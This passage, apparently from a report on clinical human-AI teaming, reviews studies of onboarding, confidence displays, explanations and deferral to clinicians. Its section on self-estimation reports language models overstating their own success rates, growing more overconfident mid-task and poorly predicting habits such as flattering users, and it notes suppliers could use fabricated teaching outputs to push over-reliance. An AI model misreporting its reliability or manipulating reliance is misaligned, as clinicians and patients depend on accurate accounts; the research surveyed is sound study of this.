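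The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the labelling of prescription devices to include the hazards and precautions that practitioners need to know to use them safely. Some decision-support software falls outside the FDA's device rules if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2024, ONC, the federal health IT regulator, published a rule requiring developers of certified health-record software to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, training data and known risks. ONC proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025, so hospitals that want the information should ask for it in their contracts.

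None of these rules specifies how well users must be able to predict a system's errors. A hospital could have complete instructions and training records while its nurses still wrongly believed that the insulin pump read the drug chart.

### Warning users about particular cases

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested warnings shown on screen beside the cases they concerned. The 225 participants, all online workers, judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, a third worked without AI and a third saw an AI's answers. The remaining third saw the answers and a warning whenever a case belonged to a group the AI often got wrong. A warning might state that the AI was only 20% accurate for this type of review.

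The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control its errors. Each participant saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, 2 of the 5 in one group of cases where it was weak, and 1 of the 5 in another such group.

| Task | Cases with a warning | Accuracy with AI and warnings, compared with no AI | Compared with AI and no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Fewer than 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher, by 6 to 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval) | No significant difference |
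| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two similar wrens; two similar woodpeckers | Higher, by 0 to 16 points | No significant difference |

The overall results therefore don't show that the warnings added anything to the AI's answers. But with about 25 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

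The warnings helped most clearly with the two woodpeckers. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on these birds than people who had no AI, but participants who saw the warnings did not. Evidently they could tell the birds apart once they had a reason to check. In the satellite task, people without AI already classified about 90% of images correctly, so the warnings could add little.

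The warnings about fake reviews made no detectable difference to accuracy on the reviews they described. Participants chose between two answers, so when the AI was right in one case out of five, the opposite answer was right in the other four. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on ordinary reviews and reversed it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for always accepting it. Participants don't seem to have worked this out. A warning that told them to choose the other answer might have helped more, but the experiments did not test one.

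The paper attributes much of the improvement to participants relying more on the AI where it had no known weakness. But on those cases, participants who saw the AI's answers did better than people without AI whether or not they also saw warnings, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two AI groups. The warnings also had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

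The paper recommends that warnings be simple, concern only common or serious failures, and help the user decide what to do. On the ward with the deterioration alert, a warning might read, "This score uses a breathing rate from nine hours ago. Count it again."

### Choosing which cases to teach

An on-screen warning works only if the software can recognise a doubtful case when it arises. Onboarding teaches users to recognise such cases themselves, through structured instruction about a particular system before they use it. Staff have limited time, so a hospital must choose the few cases that will teach them the most.

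In 2021, Mozannar and colleagues developed a method for picking teaching examples from a large set of cases with known answers. For each case, a program estimates whether the person or the system is more likely to be right. It then predicts what a user would learn from studying each possible example. The researchers assumed that users would apply an example's lesson to similar cases and handle other cases as before. If several lessons applied to a new case, those from the most similar examples would count most.

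The program chooses examples one at a time. At each step, it picks the example, and the range of similar cases around it, that would prevent the most errors given what the user has already learned. Mozannar and colleagues proved that this simple procedure can't do much worse than the best possible choice of the same number of examples:

errors after teaching ≤ 0.63 × errors with the best possible examples + 0.37 × errors with no teaching

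If an untaught user would make 100 errors and the best possible examples would reduce them to 40, the examples the program chooses would leave her with at most 62. The guarantee holds only if she learns exactly as the researchers assumed and the same choice is right for all the cases within each example's range.

Simulated users who did learn this way improved from 91.0% to 96.3% on an image task after only four examples. In another simulation, the benefit fell by about two-thirds when the program had no information about users' own errors. A hospital using the method would therefore need to know where its staff make mistakes as well as where the system does.

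Real people gained much less. Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They simulated an AI that was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. One group of 50 studied nine examples. For each, they answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, compared two contrasting examples, and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. Another 50 received no teaching. Everyone then got 15 questions and could answer each one themselves or leave it to the AI.

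The taught group averaged 58.2 and the untaught group 57.6 on a 0-to-100 scale of how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The comparison put the taught group at somewhat of a disadvantage, because only untaught participants could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Taught participants scored higher than untaught participants on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but lower on those they passed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

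Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote accurate rules. Those 25 scored 62.8 on average, compared with 53.5 for the rest. This difference may partly reflect ability or effort, since careful readers are likely both to find the right rule and to answer more questions correctly.

Even the participants with accurate rules often failed to follow them. The AI scored 53.4 on the questions they passed to it, only slightly above its average of 46.7 on all questions. On the topics they had studied, anyone who followed an accurate rule would have passed the AI only questions it always got right. The rules they had written were on the screen beside each question, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. They may have had trouble recognising the topic, or found it easier to pass the question to the AI than to read the passage.

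### Turning errors into rules

Because half of the participants had drawn the wrong lessons, the 2023 method has software write the rules. Mozannar and colleagues called it IntegrAI. It works as follows:

1. Record how people do the task alone, and how they do it with the system before any teaching, including when they accept its answer.
2. For each case, work out whether it would have been better to accept the system's answer or ignore it.
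3. Convert each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases have similar numbers.
4. Search for a group of similar cases in which one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most errors compared with what people do now. The group has to be a reasonable size, and most of its cases must call for the same choice.
5. Repeat the search until there are enough groups or no new one would help much.
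6. Give an LLM written descriptions of some cases inside the group and some outside it, and ask it to describe what sets the group apart.
7. Find a case outside the group that fits this description and a case inside that fits it badly. Give both to the LLM, ask for a better description, and repeat.

In the researchers' example, a group consisted of photographs of motorways at night with no cars. The LLM's first description did not mention that the roads had no cars, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The program then found a caption from outside the group about a busy city street at night. After two revisions, the description specified a clear and uncongested road.

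The comparison in step 4 determines what is worth teaching. An invented test of the wound tool shows how:

| Photographs | Tool right | Nurses right on their own | What nurses do now | Right now | Best rule | Right with the rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dark ones | 60 | 75 | Accept every answer | 60 | Ignore the tool | 75 | 15 |
| 200 with stitches | 180 | 150 | Accept half, at random | 165 | Use the tool | 180 | 15 |
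| 100 with tattoos | 30 | 80 | Ignore every answer | 80 | Ignore the tool | 80 | 0 |

The tool performs worst on tattooed skin, but the nurses already ignore it there, so teaching them about that weakness would not help. A list of the tool's worst failures would have put tattoos at the top and omitted stitches, where nurses get answers wrong because they doubt the tool too much.

Each group becomes a short lesson. The user attempts one case from the group and learns whether she and the system were right. She then sees the rule, the description of the group, how accurate people and the system are on it, and more cases from it. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

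### When onboarding helped

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on blurred road photographs and on multiple-choice questions from a standard LLM test. GPT-3.5 answered each question and gave a one-sentence explanation. They assigned about 50 online workers to each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
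| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and a recommendation to use or ignore it | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Another version of the onboarding, which found groups by a different method and left out the descriptions, reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no onboarding, but the difference between the two versions could also be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence for onboarding than for this way of choosing the lessons.

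Adding recommendations to the onboarding did not help. Participants given both pressed the "Use AI" button for 66.5% of images, compared with 25.5% after onboarding alone, and were about as accurate as the AI alone. They may have been following the recommendations instead of judging each image.

Onboarding made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest two reasons. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people, so using it was usually right whatever the topic. The AI also often expressed uncertainty in its explanations, which already gave participants a reason to doubt the answer. Recommendations without onboarding appeared to reduce accuracy by about five points, though this could be due to chance, and added about six seconds per question.

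Onboarding seems most likely to help when people and the system are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, and when the system gives little sign of its own errors. A ward could use its own test results to check for these conditions before paying for a course. It should also choose the teaching cases itself, or have someone other than the supplier choose them. Mozannar and colleagues warned in 2021 that fabricated outputs in the teaching phase could manipulate workers into relying on a system.

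### Knowing how AI works and knowing where it fails

General AI literacy means knowing what is true of a whole class of systems, for instance that LLMs can invent facts, while system-specific knowledge means knowing how one system fails, for instance that the discharge software doesn't receive a cardiologist's note until the afternoon. Staff with only general knowledge have a reason to ask what a new system might get wrong, but they don't know which drug list to check. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on LLMs, but wrong advice still misled them.

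Courses on AI often explain how the technology works. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an explanation helps people oversee a writing assistant. They recruited 48 people with little experience of such tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how an LLM generated the suggestions and how the software filtered them.

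Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job. Whenever they pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had deliberately put a spelling or grammatical error in two of every five suggestions.

Participants who had seen the longer video correctly answered more questions about how the assistant worked and found it easier to use. But their letters contained more errors relative to their length, a moderate and statistically significant difference. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made participants trust it too much.

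The result should be replicated before anyone concludes that explanations are harmful. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and in their pilot study with eight people, those who had learned how the system worked accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions (11% against 22%). In the main experiment, only 42% of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. Native language had no significant effect on how many faulty suggestions participants accepted, but 48 people may have been too few to detect one.

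Another possible explanation is that the longer video described how the software filtered suggestions before showing them, and some participants inferred that it removed the bad ones. Neither video covered the planted errors, so participants learned more about the system but nothing about when it makes errors. A hospital course that explains neural networks but not the local software's known failures could have the same gap.

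### Practising in a simulation

Some of the participants wrote accurate rules and then ignored them, which suggests that users need practice as well as information. Hospitals already use simulations to rehearse emergencies. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) proposes including AI systems in these exercises as participants with a defined role. Staff would learn the system's role, scope and known limitations beforehand. Instructors would then expose them to its errors during the exercise, so that they could practise overriding it without harming anyone. Afterwards, the group would discuss what each person had expected from the system and how they had responded when it was wrong.

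This approach would suit the insulin pump from the opening example. If a nurse left the simulated insulin running after the alarm, the discussion could show whether she had misunderstood the pump or had been too busy to check.

Shaikh and Eppich recommend that the simulated system match the real one in how it fails, how fast it responds and how it expresses uncertainty. A simulated pump that always explained its alarms clearly would prepare staff badly for a real pump that didn't. They also point out that the standard methods for scoring teamwork in simulations don't measure whether people override an AI system at the right times.

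Their paper is a proposal and does not include a trial. They call for studies that follow trainees into clinical practice, because someone who overrides a faulty system in an exercise may not do so on a ward. Staff also know that instructors often plant errors, so they may be more suspicious in a simulation than at work.

### Whether anyone can teach users about an LLM

Teaching people where an LLM fails may seem hopeless, because an LLM can attempt almost any written task and its developer may change it several times a year. The results with GPT-3.5 give this objection some support, since onboarding brought no gain on questions drawn from many subjects.

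A hospital needs to teach staff about only a few handovers, not everything the model can do. For example, software that drafts discharge summaries uses the model for one task, with set instructions and a known set of records. The hospital can compare a sample of drafts with the full facts and look for patterns, such as omitted drug changes or wrongly expanded abbreviations. There are far fewer of these patterns than mistakes the model could make in conversation.

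Some of the failures also come from the workflow, so a new model won't remove them. For example, the lesson "check any treatment that changed today" remains useful until someone changes how the cardiologist's notes reach the software.

Other failures will change with the model, and staff may need retraining after an update. Software can reduce the work. IntegrAI finds groups and writes descriptions automatically, and the paper on warnings proposes that developers issue new descriptions with each new version. But someone still has to establish the right answers for new cases and record how staff handle them. The method would also need adapting for documents, because both experiments tested answers that were either right or wrong, while a summary can contain 30 correct statements and one dangerous omission.

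The case for teaching users what a system can do is weakest for a general chatbot, because nobody can list its failures across every question a doctor might type. A hospital can still teach staff which records the chatbot can't see, which details they must supply, and where to check its answers.

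## Designing the handover itself

A nurse who has learned where a system fails may still not think of it during a night shift. Designers can show her that information on the screen at handover, or change the work so that the outcome depends less on her memory.

### Confidence displays

The simplest aid is a number beside each output giving the chance that the output is right. The number helps a user decide what to check only if it tends to be lower for wrong outputs.

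Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tested such a display with online participants in the United States. Participants judged from five facts about a person whether he or she earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who worked alone were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.0% for those who saw an AI system's answer and its confidence. The display led participants to accept more of the system's correct answers, but also more of its wrong ones.

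Chat-style models can also give a confidence figure with each answer, but these figures can be much less informative. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight models whether single images from brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. MedGemma-4B, a medical model, averaged 95% confidence while missing more than half of the abnormal images. Gemma-4-12B averaged 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it reported one that wasn't there, so the figure would not help a doctor tell the two apart.

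A developer could scale all these figures down, which might improve their calibration. But the cases would stay in the same order, so the wrong answers would be no easier to find.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) evaluated five LLMs on clinical tasks and found that they often remained highly confident when they lacked the information they needed. Wording the prompt to stress uncertainty made no meaningful difference. A model can therefore report 90% confidence whether or not the record it used is complete.

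*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) warns that a confidence display can reassure users when it doesn't show which data are missing, and proposes displaying missing data alongside confidence. The paper reports no trial of this design. One practical advantage is that software can often detect a missing record without estimating its own accuracy. A discharge summary might include the line "No cardiology notes received since 9 a.m.", so the junior doctor would know to call cardiology.

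### Explanations

Some systems also show what influenced an output, for example by colouring the parts of an X-ray that mattered most. In principle, a doctor who sees that a system has used irrelevant evidence can reject its answer.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment, published in the medical journal *JAMA* and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They worked on two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of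 coloured X-rays.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, compared with 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

One biased model in effect detected a patient's age and presented it as a prediction of pneumonia. The University of Michigan shows an X-ray on which this model's explanation highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, but no part of the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

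The explanations' effect on the harm from biased models could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The coloured image could only help a clinician notice the highlighted bones. To benefit, she also had to realise that the highlighting meant the prediction was unreliable, and then make the diagnosis herself.

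Explanations have added little in other tests too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI system's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which areas of the scan had influenced the predictions. The last gain was not statistically significant.

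An explanation may be more useful when it covers what is still uncertain. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, experts worked with an LLM that pointed out and explained uncertainty in a diagnosis. They recognised uncertain cases 10.7% better than experts working alone, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate. Recognising uncertainty could still help a patient if it led to another test.

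Greengrass points out that a written explanation from an opaque model is another output and may not describe how the model reached its answer. The user then has to verify both the answer and the explanation. Fluent reasoning can hide the need for this second check, as it did for the medical students who found explanations equally persuasive whether the advice was right or wrong.

### Comparing the person with the system

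Telling a doctor that a system is probably wrong doesn't help her if she is even more likely to be wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore designed interfaces that use an estimate of each participant's chance of being right as well as the system's.

Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. Software inferred the rules the participant seemed to be using, and the participant corrected them. For each new case, the software found similar cases with known answers and worked out how often the corrected rules would have given the right answer, giving more weight to the most similar cases.

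Ma and colleagues then compared five conditions, using 289 valid responses. The AI system alone was right 70% of the time.

| What the participant saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The system's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The system's answer and both estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| The system's answer, but only after giving her own if she was more likely to be right | 76.7% |
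| An explanation, with the system's answer hidden if she was more likely to be right | 75.4% |

Only the design that sometimes asked participants to answer first made them significantly more accurate than the confidence display did. The differences for the other two designs were less certain. Participants using the new designs accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, with no significant difference in how often they accepted correct ones. Hiding the system's answer also meant that participants sometimes missed correct advice.

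Income prediction is an easy setting for this method. Each case had five facts and two possible answers, and each participant spent time correcting the rules. A ward doctor's reasoning is much harder to reduce to rules, and an inflated estimate of her ability could make her dismiss good advice. Ma and colleagues raise this danger, which is partly why two of their designs do not display the estimates.

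Greengrass would not let software estimate a clinician's competence. He argues that clinicians may hide their doubts if they fear being judged on the record later. His proposed system could adjust its support based on how a clinician handled similar cases, but could not turn that history into a score. A hospital could get part of the benefit of Ma and colleagues' approach without scoring individuals by measuring where its staff as a group do better than the system.

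### Asking for a judgement first

A commit-first check asks the user to record her own answer before she sees the system's, so it can't be a copy and any disagreement is visible. One of Ma and colleagues' participants said that, after careful thought, "I would stick to my own opinion". Sticking to an opinion helps when it is right, so the check makes sense mainly where the user is likely to do better than the system.

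Restricting the check also saves time. Suppose a doctor reviews 60 X-rays in a shift and takes 30 seconds to record an opinion on each, or 30 minutes in total. If this prevents one error in every 200 X-rays, preventing each error takes 100 minutes. Now suppose four-fifths of the preventable errors occur in one-fifth of the X-rays, and the hospital can identify this group. Recording opinions on only those 40 X-rays in every 200 takes 20 minutes and prevents 0.8 errors on average, which is 25 minutes per error prevented.

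In an emergency, even 30 seconds may be too long. Greengrass proposes that the system invite the clinician to answer first but go ahead if she doesn't. He would skip the question when a delay could harm the patient, as with a suspected stroke, falling blood pressure or a dangerous blood result that the clinician hasn't noticed.

The check can catch only what the user knows. Discharge software could prompt a junior doctor to list the day's drug changes before it showed her the draft. If she had made a change that was missing from the draft, she would probably notice. But if a cardiologist had stopped a drug while she was elsewhere and the draft left that out, her list would omit it too.

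### Deferral

With deferral, the system selects which cases go to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which the person sees the system's answer and decides whether to accept it.

For a case x, let s(x) be the chance that the system is wrong and p(x) the chance that the person is wrong. The system passes the case on when

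s(x) − p(x) > c.

The threshold c represents the cost of using the person's time. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes the rule with such a threshold. If c is zero, each case goes to the person or the AI, whichever is less likely to be wrong, which is the rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). This gives the fewest errors possible from choosing between them if both error estimates are correct.

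The wound tool from the earlier example shows how the rule works on 400 photographs:

| Photographs | Tool wrong | Nurses wrong | Difference | Who decides if c = 0 | Who decides if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dark ones | 40% | 25% | 0.15 | Nurse | Tool |
| 200 with stitches | 10% | 25% | −0.15 | Tool | Tool |
| 100 with tattoos | 70% | 20% | 0.50 | Nurse | Nurse |

The tool alone would get 270 photographs right, and the nurses alone would get 305. When c is zero, the two together get 335 right and the nurses handle 200 photographs. When c is 0.2, they get 320 right and the nurses handle only 100. The hospital has to decide whether reducing the nurses' workload by 100 photographs is worth 15 more errors.

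*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A deferral program that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better than these. When the program could also choose a radiologist with AI help, it reached 97.5% accuracy and passed 38.2% of cases to a radiologist.

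One of the best versions of this program used only the name of the finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and nothing from the image. In effect, it had learned a short list of which findings to leave to the AI, which to give to a radiologist, and when to attach the AI's reading. A hospital could print such a list and check it against its own results.

The result may not carry over to a working department. Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the researchers pooled their readings as if they came from one expert. A real department has to send each case to a particular radiologist. The method also did well on two larger collections of X-rays, but for those the researchers simulated both the AI and the effect of its help.

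Other studies suggest that deferral could reduce clinicians' workload. Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC, a program that chooses between an AI system's reading of a scan and a clinician's. On past UK breast-screening records, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For staging liver disease, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a combined system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early disease.

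How much work a program saves depends on how well it selects the cases it passes on. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two programs that detected fluid around the lungs equally well. The one that accounted for diagnostic uncertainty passed on 36% of patients, and the other passed on 69%.

CoDoC and the program by Sun and colleagues both used readings that clinicians had already made. No clinician received a case with a message that an AI system had declined to decide it, so these results don't show how clinicians would respond to that message.

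### Whether a system can estimate its own errors

Deferral can do harm if the system underestimates its errors. If the wound tool estimated its error rate on tattooed skin at 10% instead of 70%, it would keep those photographs rather than defer them to the nurses. With c at zero, right answers would fall from 335 to 285, fewer than the nurses would get alone.

LLMs often overestimate what they can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed some improvement.

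The researchers then offered each model a series of nine programming jobs. A model gained $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, and could decline any job. They chose jobs that the model would complete about half the time, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its choices after failures, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the jobs, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which jobs it would fail.

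In a third experiment, models estimated their chance of success after each step of a longer programming task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only one of the ten models tested, GPT-4o, became substantially less overconfident. A system that becomes more overconfident as it works may hand over too late, when a person has the most work to undo. Newer models have since replaced these, and writing code differs from clinical work, so the effect may be larger or smaller on a ward.

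Newer models also overestimate their own success rates, to different degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks they carried out by typing computer commands. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

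More capable models don't seem to be better at predicting their own habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models could predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would flatter a user. The most advanced models were not detectably better at this than small ones, and their predictions matched the small models' behaviour about as well as their own. The study covered habits rather than success on tasks, but it suggests that developers can't assume a more capable model will be better at reporting its own weaknesses.

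The brain-scan study tested confidence figures as a deferral rule, in which the system keeps a case if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes it to a clinician. For patients treated for brain tumours, no threshold gave any of the eight models an error rate of 5% or less on the cases it kept, even though Sabbaghziarani and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right. With a 10% limit on errors, one model could keep about a quarter of the images, and the others at most 2.5%.

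Testing on healthy volunteers gave a misleadingly good result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 84% of the volunteers' images because it rarely reported an abnormality, but it found only 4% of the abnormalities in the patients. A hospital that tested the rule on healthy people would have preferred some of the models that missed the most tumours. The models were fairly small and saw one image at a time. Larger models with complete scans might do better, but the hospital would still need to test them on the kinds of patients it treats.

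The wording of the handover option can affect how often a model uses it. *CLEAR* (2026) gave LLMs medical questions with differently worded options for avoiding a wrong answer. On average, the models used the option most when it meant rejecting all the answers, less when it meant admitting that they didn't know, and least when it meant seeking help from others. A developer who only tells a model to "ask a doctor if unsure" may therefore get few requests for help.

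A safer approach is to estimate errors from outside the model. CoDoC and the program by Sun and colleagues both learned from records of when the AI and the clinicians had been right, rather than from an LLM's description of its own abilities. For missing information, a fixed rule may be enough. If discharge software can detect that a dictated note is still waiting for transcription, it can refer the draft to a doctor regardless of the model's stated confidence.

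### When the system misjudges the person

The deferral rule also needs an estimate of how likely the person is to be wrong, and that estimate can go out of date. Suppose the nurses' 25% error rate on dark wound photographs comes from a daytime test. At night, a nurse covering two wards is wrong on 45% of them, while the tool is still wrong on 40%. The rule still sends her the photographs, which now leads to more errors than letting the tool decide.

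Researchers have begun to account for such changes in deferral programs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* covers experts whose performance changes, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) covers tiredness, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) covers limits on how many cases each expert can take.

Receiving a deferred case may itself affect a clinician's judgement. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model at all. They may have taken the lack of an answer to mean that the system had found nothing. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't assume that clinicians will do as well on deferred cases as they do alone. It needs to measure their accuracy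 with the deferral message on the screen.

A system that hands over control also has to leave enough time for someone to take over. For example, a device might adjust a patient's oxygen supply to keep his blood oxygen steady. His pneumonia is getting worse, so the device keeps increasing the flow. At 14:10, it predicts that it will reach its maximum flow in 22 minutes. The designer has assumed that a nurse can take over at once.

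In fact, she is helping another patient and needs eight minutes to reach the bedside. She then needs four minutes to assess him and another ten to get a doctor and start further treatment, so the whole response takes 22 minutes. An alarm at 14:10 gives her just enough time, but one at 14:25 would leave the patient without enough oxygen for about 15 minutes. The hospital should measure these times on ordinary shifts, including nights, and set the alarm early enough to allow for them.

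The device should also require someone to confirm that they are taking over before it gives up control, because the nurse may not have heard the alarm. If nobody confirms within a few minutes, the device should call another named person and keep delivering oxygen in the meantime.

### What a handover message should contain

The York guidance on insulin pumps already asks for the reason for a handover, the history and a projection. The earlier cases of missing notes and late alarms suggest adding what the system didn't check and how long the person has to act. The oxygen device's message at 14:10 might read:

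| Part of the message | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Oxygen flow is 12 litres a minute and rising. The maximum is 15." | The nurse treats it as a routine alarm |
| History | "Flow was 4 litres at 13:10. Blood oxygen has stayed at 92%." | She sees a steady 92% and thinks the patient is stable |
| Projection | "At this rate, flow will reach 15 litres at about 14:30. Blood oxygen may then fall." | She expects the device to keep coping |
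| What was not checked | "This device does not measure carbon dioxide or breathing effort, and cannot read the drug chart." | She assumes that the device has ruled out other causes |
| Time left to act | "About 20 minutes. The device will keep adjusting the flow until you press 'Take over'." | She finishes another task first, or believes the device has already stopped |

The history matters here because the device has been hiding the patient's decline by compensating for it.

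The message should state specifically what was not checked. "Does not measure carbon dioxide" suggests a blood test, while a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes" gives the nurse nothing to act on. The message should also change with the case. If a sensor fell off an hour ago, that should come before the device's permanent limitations.

Diagnostic handovers also need to distinguish possibilities that someone has excluded from those that nobody has yet investigated. Greengrass invents a case in which a man comes to hospital with chest pain after a long flight. A scan rules out a clot in his lungs, and he goes home with a diagnosis of muscular pain. When he returns 38 hours later, the system shows the new doctor that her colleagues had set aside inflammation around the heart without excluding it. She examines him for it and finds it. A summary that gave only "muscular chest pain, clot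 excluded" would have made the diagnosis look settled.

A nurse can't read five sentences while an alarm is sounding and a patient is struggling to breathe. The screen should first show the time left and what the device is doing, then the reason and the most important missing check. A small graph can follow with the history and projection.

### Improving understanding or redesigning the work

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into teaching users about a system and how much into changing the work around it.

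Lynn makes a strong case that medical schools should teach students to recognise the patterns in laboratory results and vital signs that AI systems detect, because even a detailed display is useless to someone who can't interpret it. A person supervising a self-driving car can usually see at once that it is going the wrong way, but a wrong medical decision may not become apparent for days, so clinicians have to judge the AI's decision before they know its outcome.

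Understanding the system also helps users with failures that no designer predicted. A nurse who knows that the oxygen device doesn't measure breathing effort may notice that a patient is tiring even if no alarm covers this. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills also applies here, and Greengrass adds that staff may never acquire a skill if software regularly does the reasoning for them.

The first reason to redesign the handover is that informed people still often make mistakes. The drivers in the commuting study stopped watching the road, and some participants in the onboarding experiments ignored accurate rules they had written themselves. A safeguard built into the work also protects patients when the nurse is tired or is an agency nurse on her first shift.

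Greengrass, who also wants clinicians to keep their skills, draws on three properties that Zhang and colleagues proposed for safer systems. Users should be able to detect a wrong output, they should be able to correct it without too much effort, and a wrong output should not be able to trigger a serious action by itself. The third property limits the harm even when nobody notices the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues propose another redesign, which gives most X-rays either to a radiologist or to the AI so that radiologists don't have to combine their own judgement with the AI's in those cases.

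If somebody can describe a failure in advance, the handover can often be designed to prevent it. In the discharge example, the hospital knows that dictated notes arrive late. It could stop anyone from signing a summary while a note was waiting, which would protect the patient whatever the junior doctor believed about the software. Teaching her to ask about late notes would be easier to arrange, but every new doctor would have to remember to ask every time.

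The redesigned software would still have an error boundary. Doctors would soon learn that it blocks a summary when a note is waiting, and might assume that no treatment had changed if a summary wasn't blocked. If the cardiologist told a nurse about a change instead of dictating it, the software would have no waiting note to detect, and the junior doctor would have less reason to ask.

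## Testing people and system together

The hospital has to observe how doctors use the redesigned discharge software, both when it works and when it fails, because testing the software alone wouldn't show whether they had begun to assume that every unblocked summary was complete. It has to do this before release and again after any important change.

### The Ohio State study

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Participants each reviewed ten past intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

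Every case came with a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI help varied between four conditions:

- no AI
- a prediction, shown as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations.

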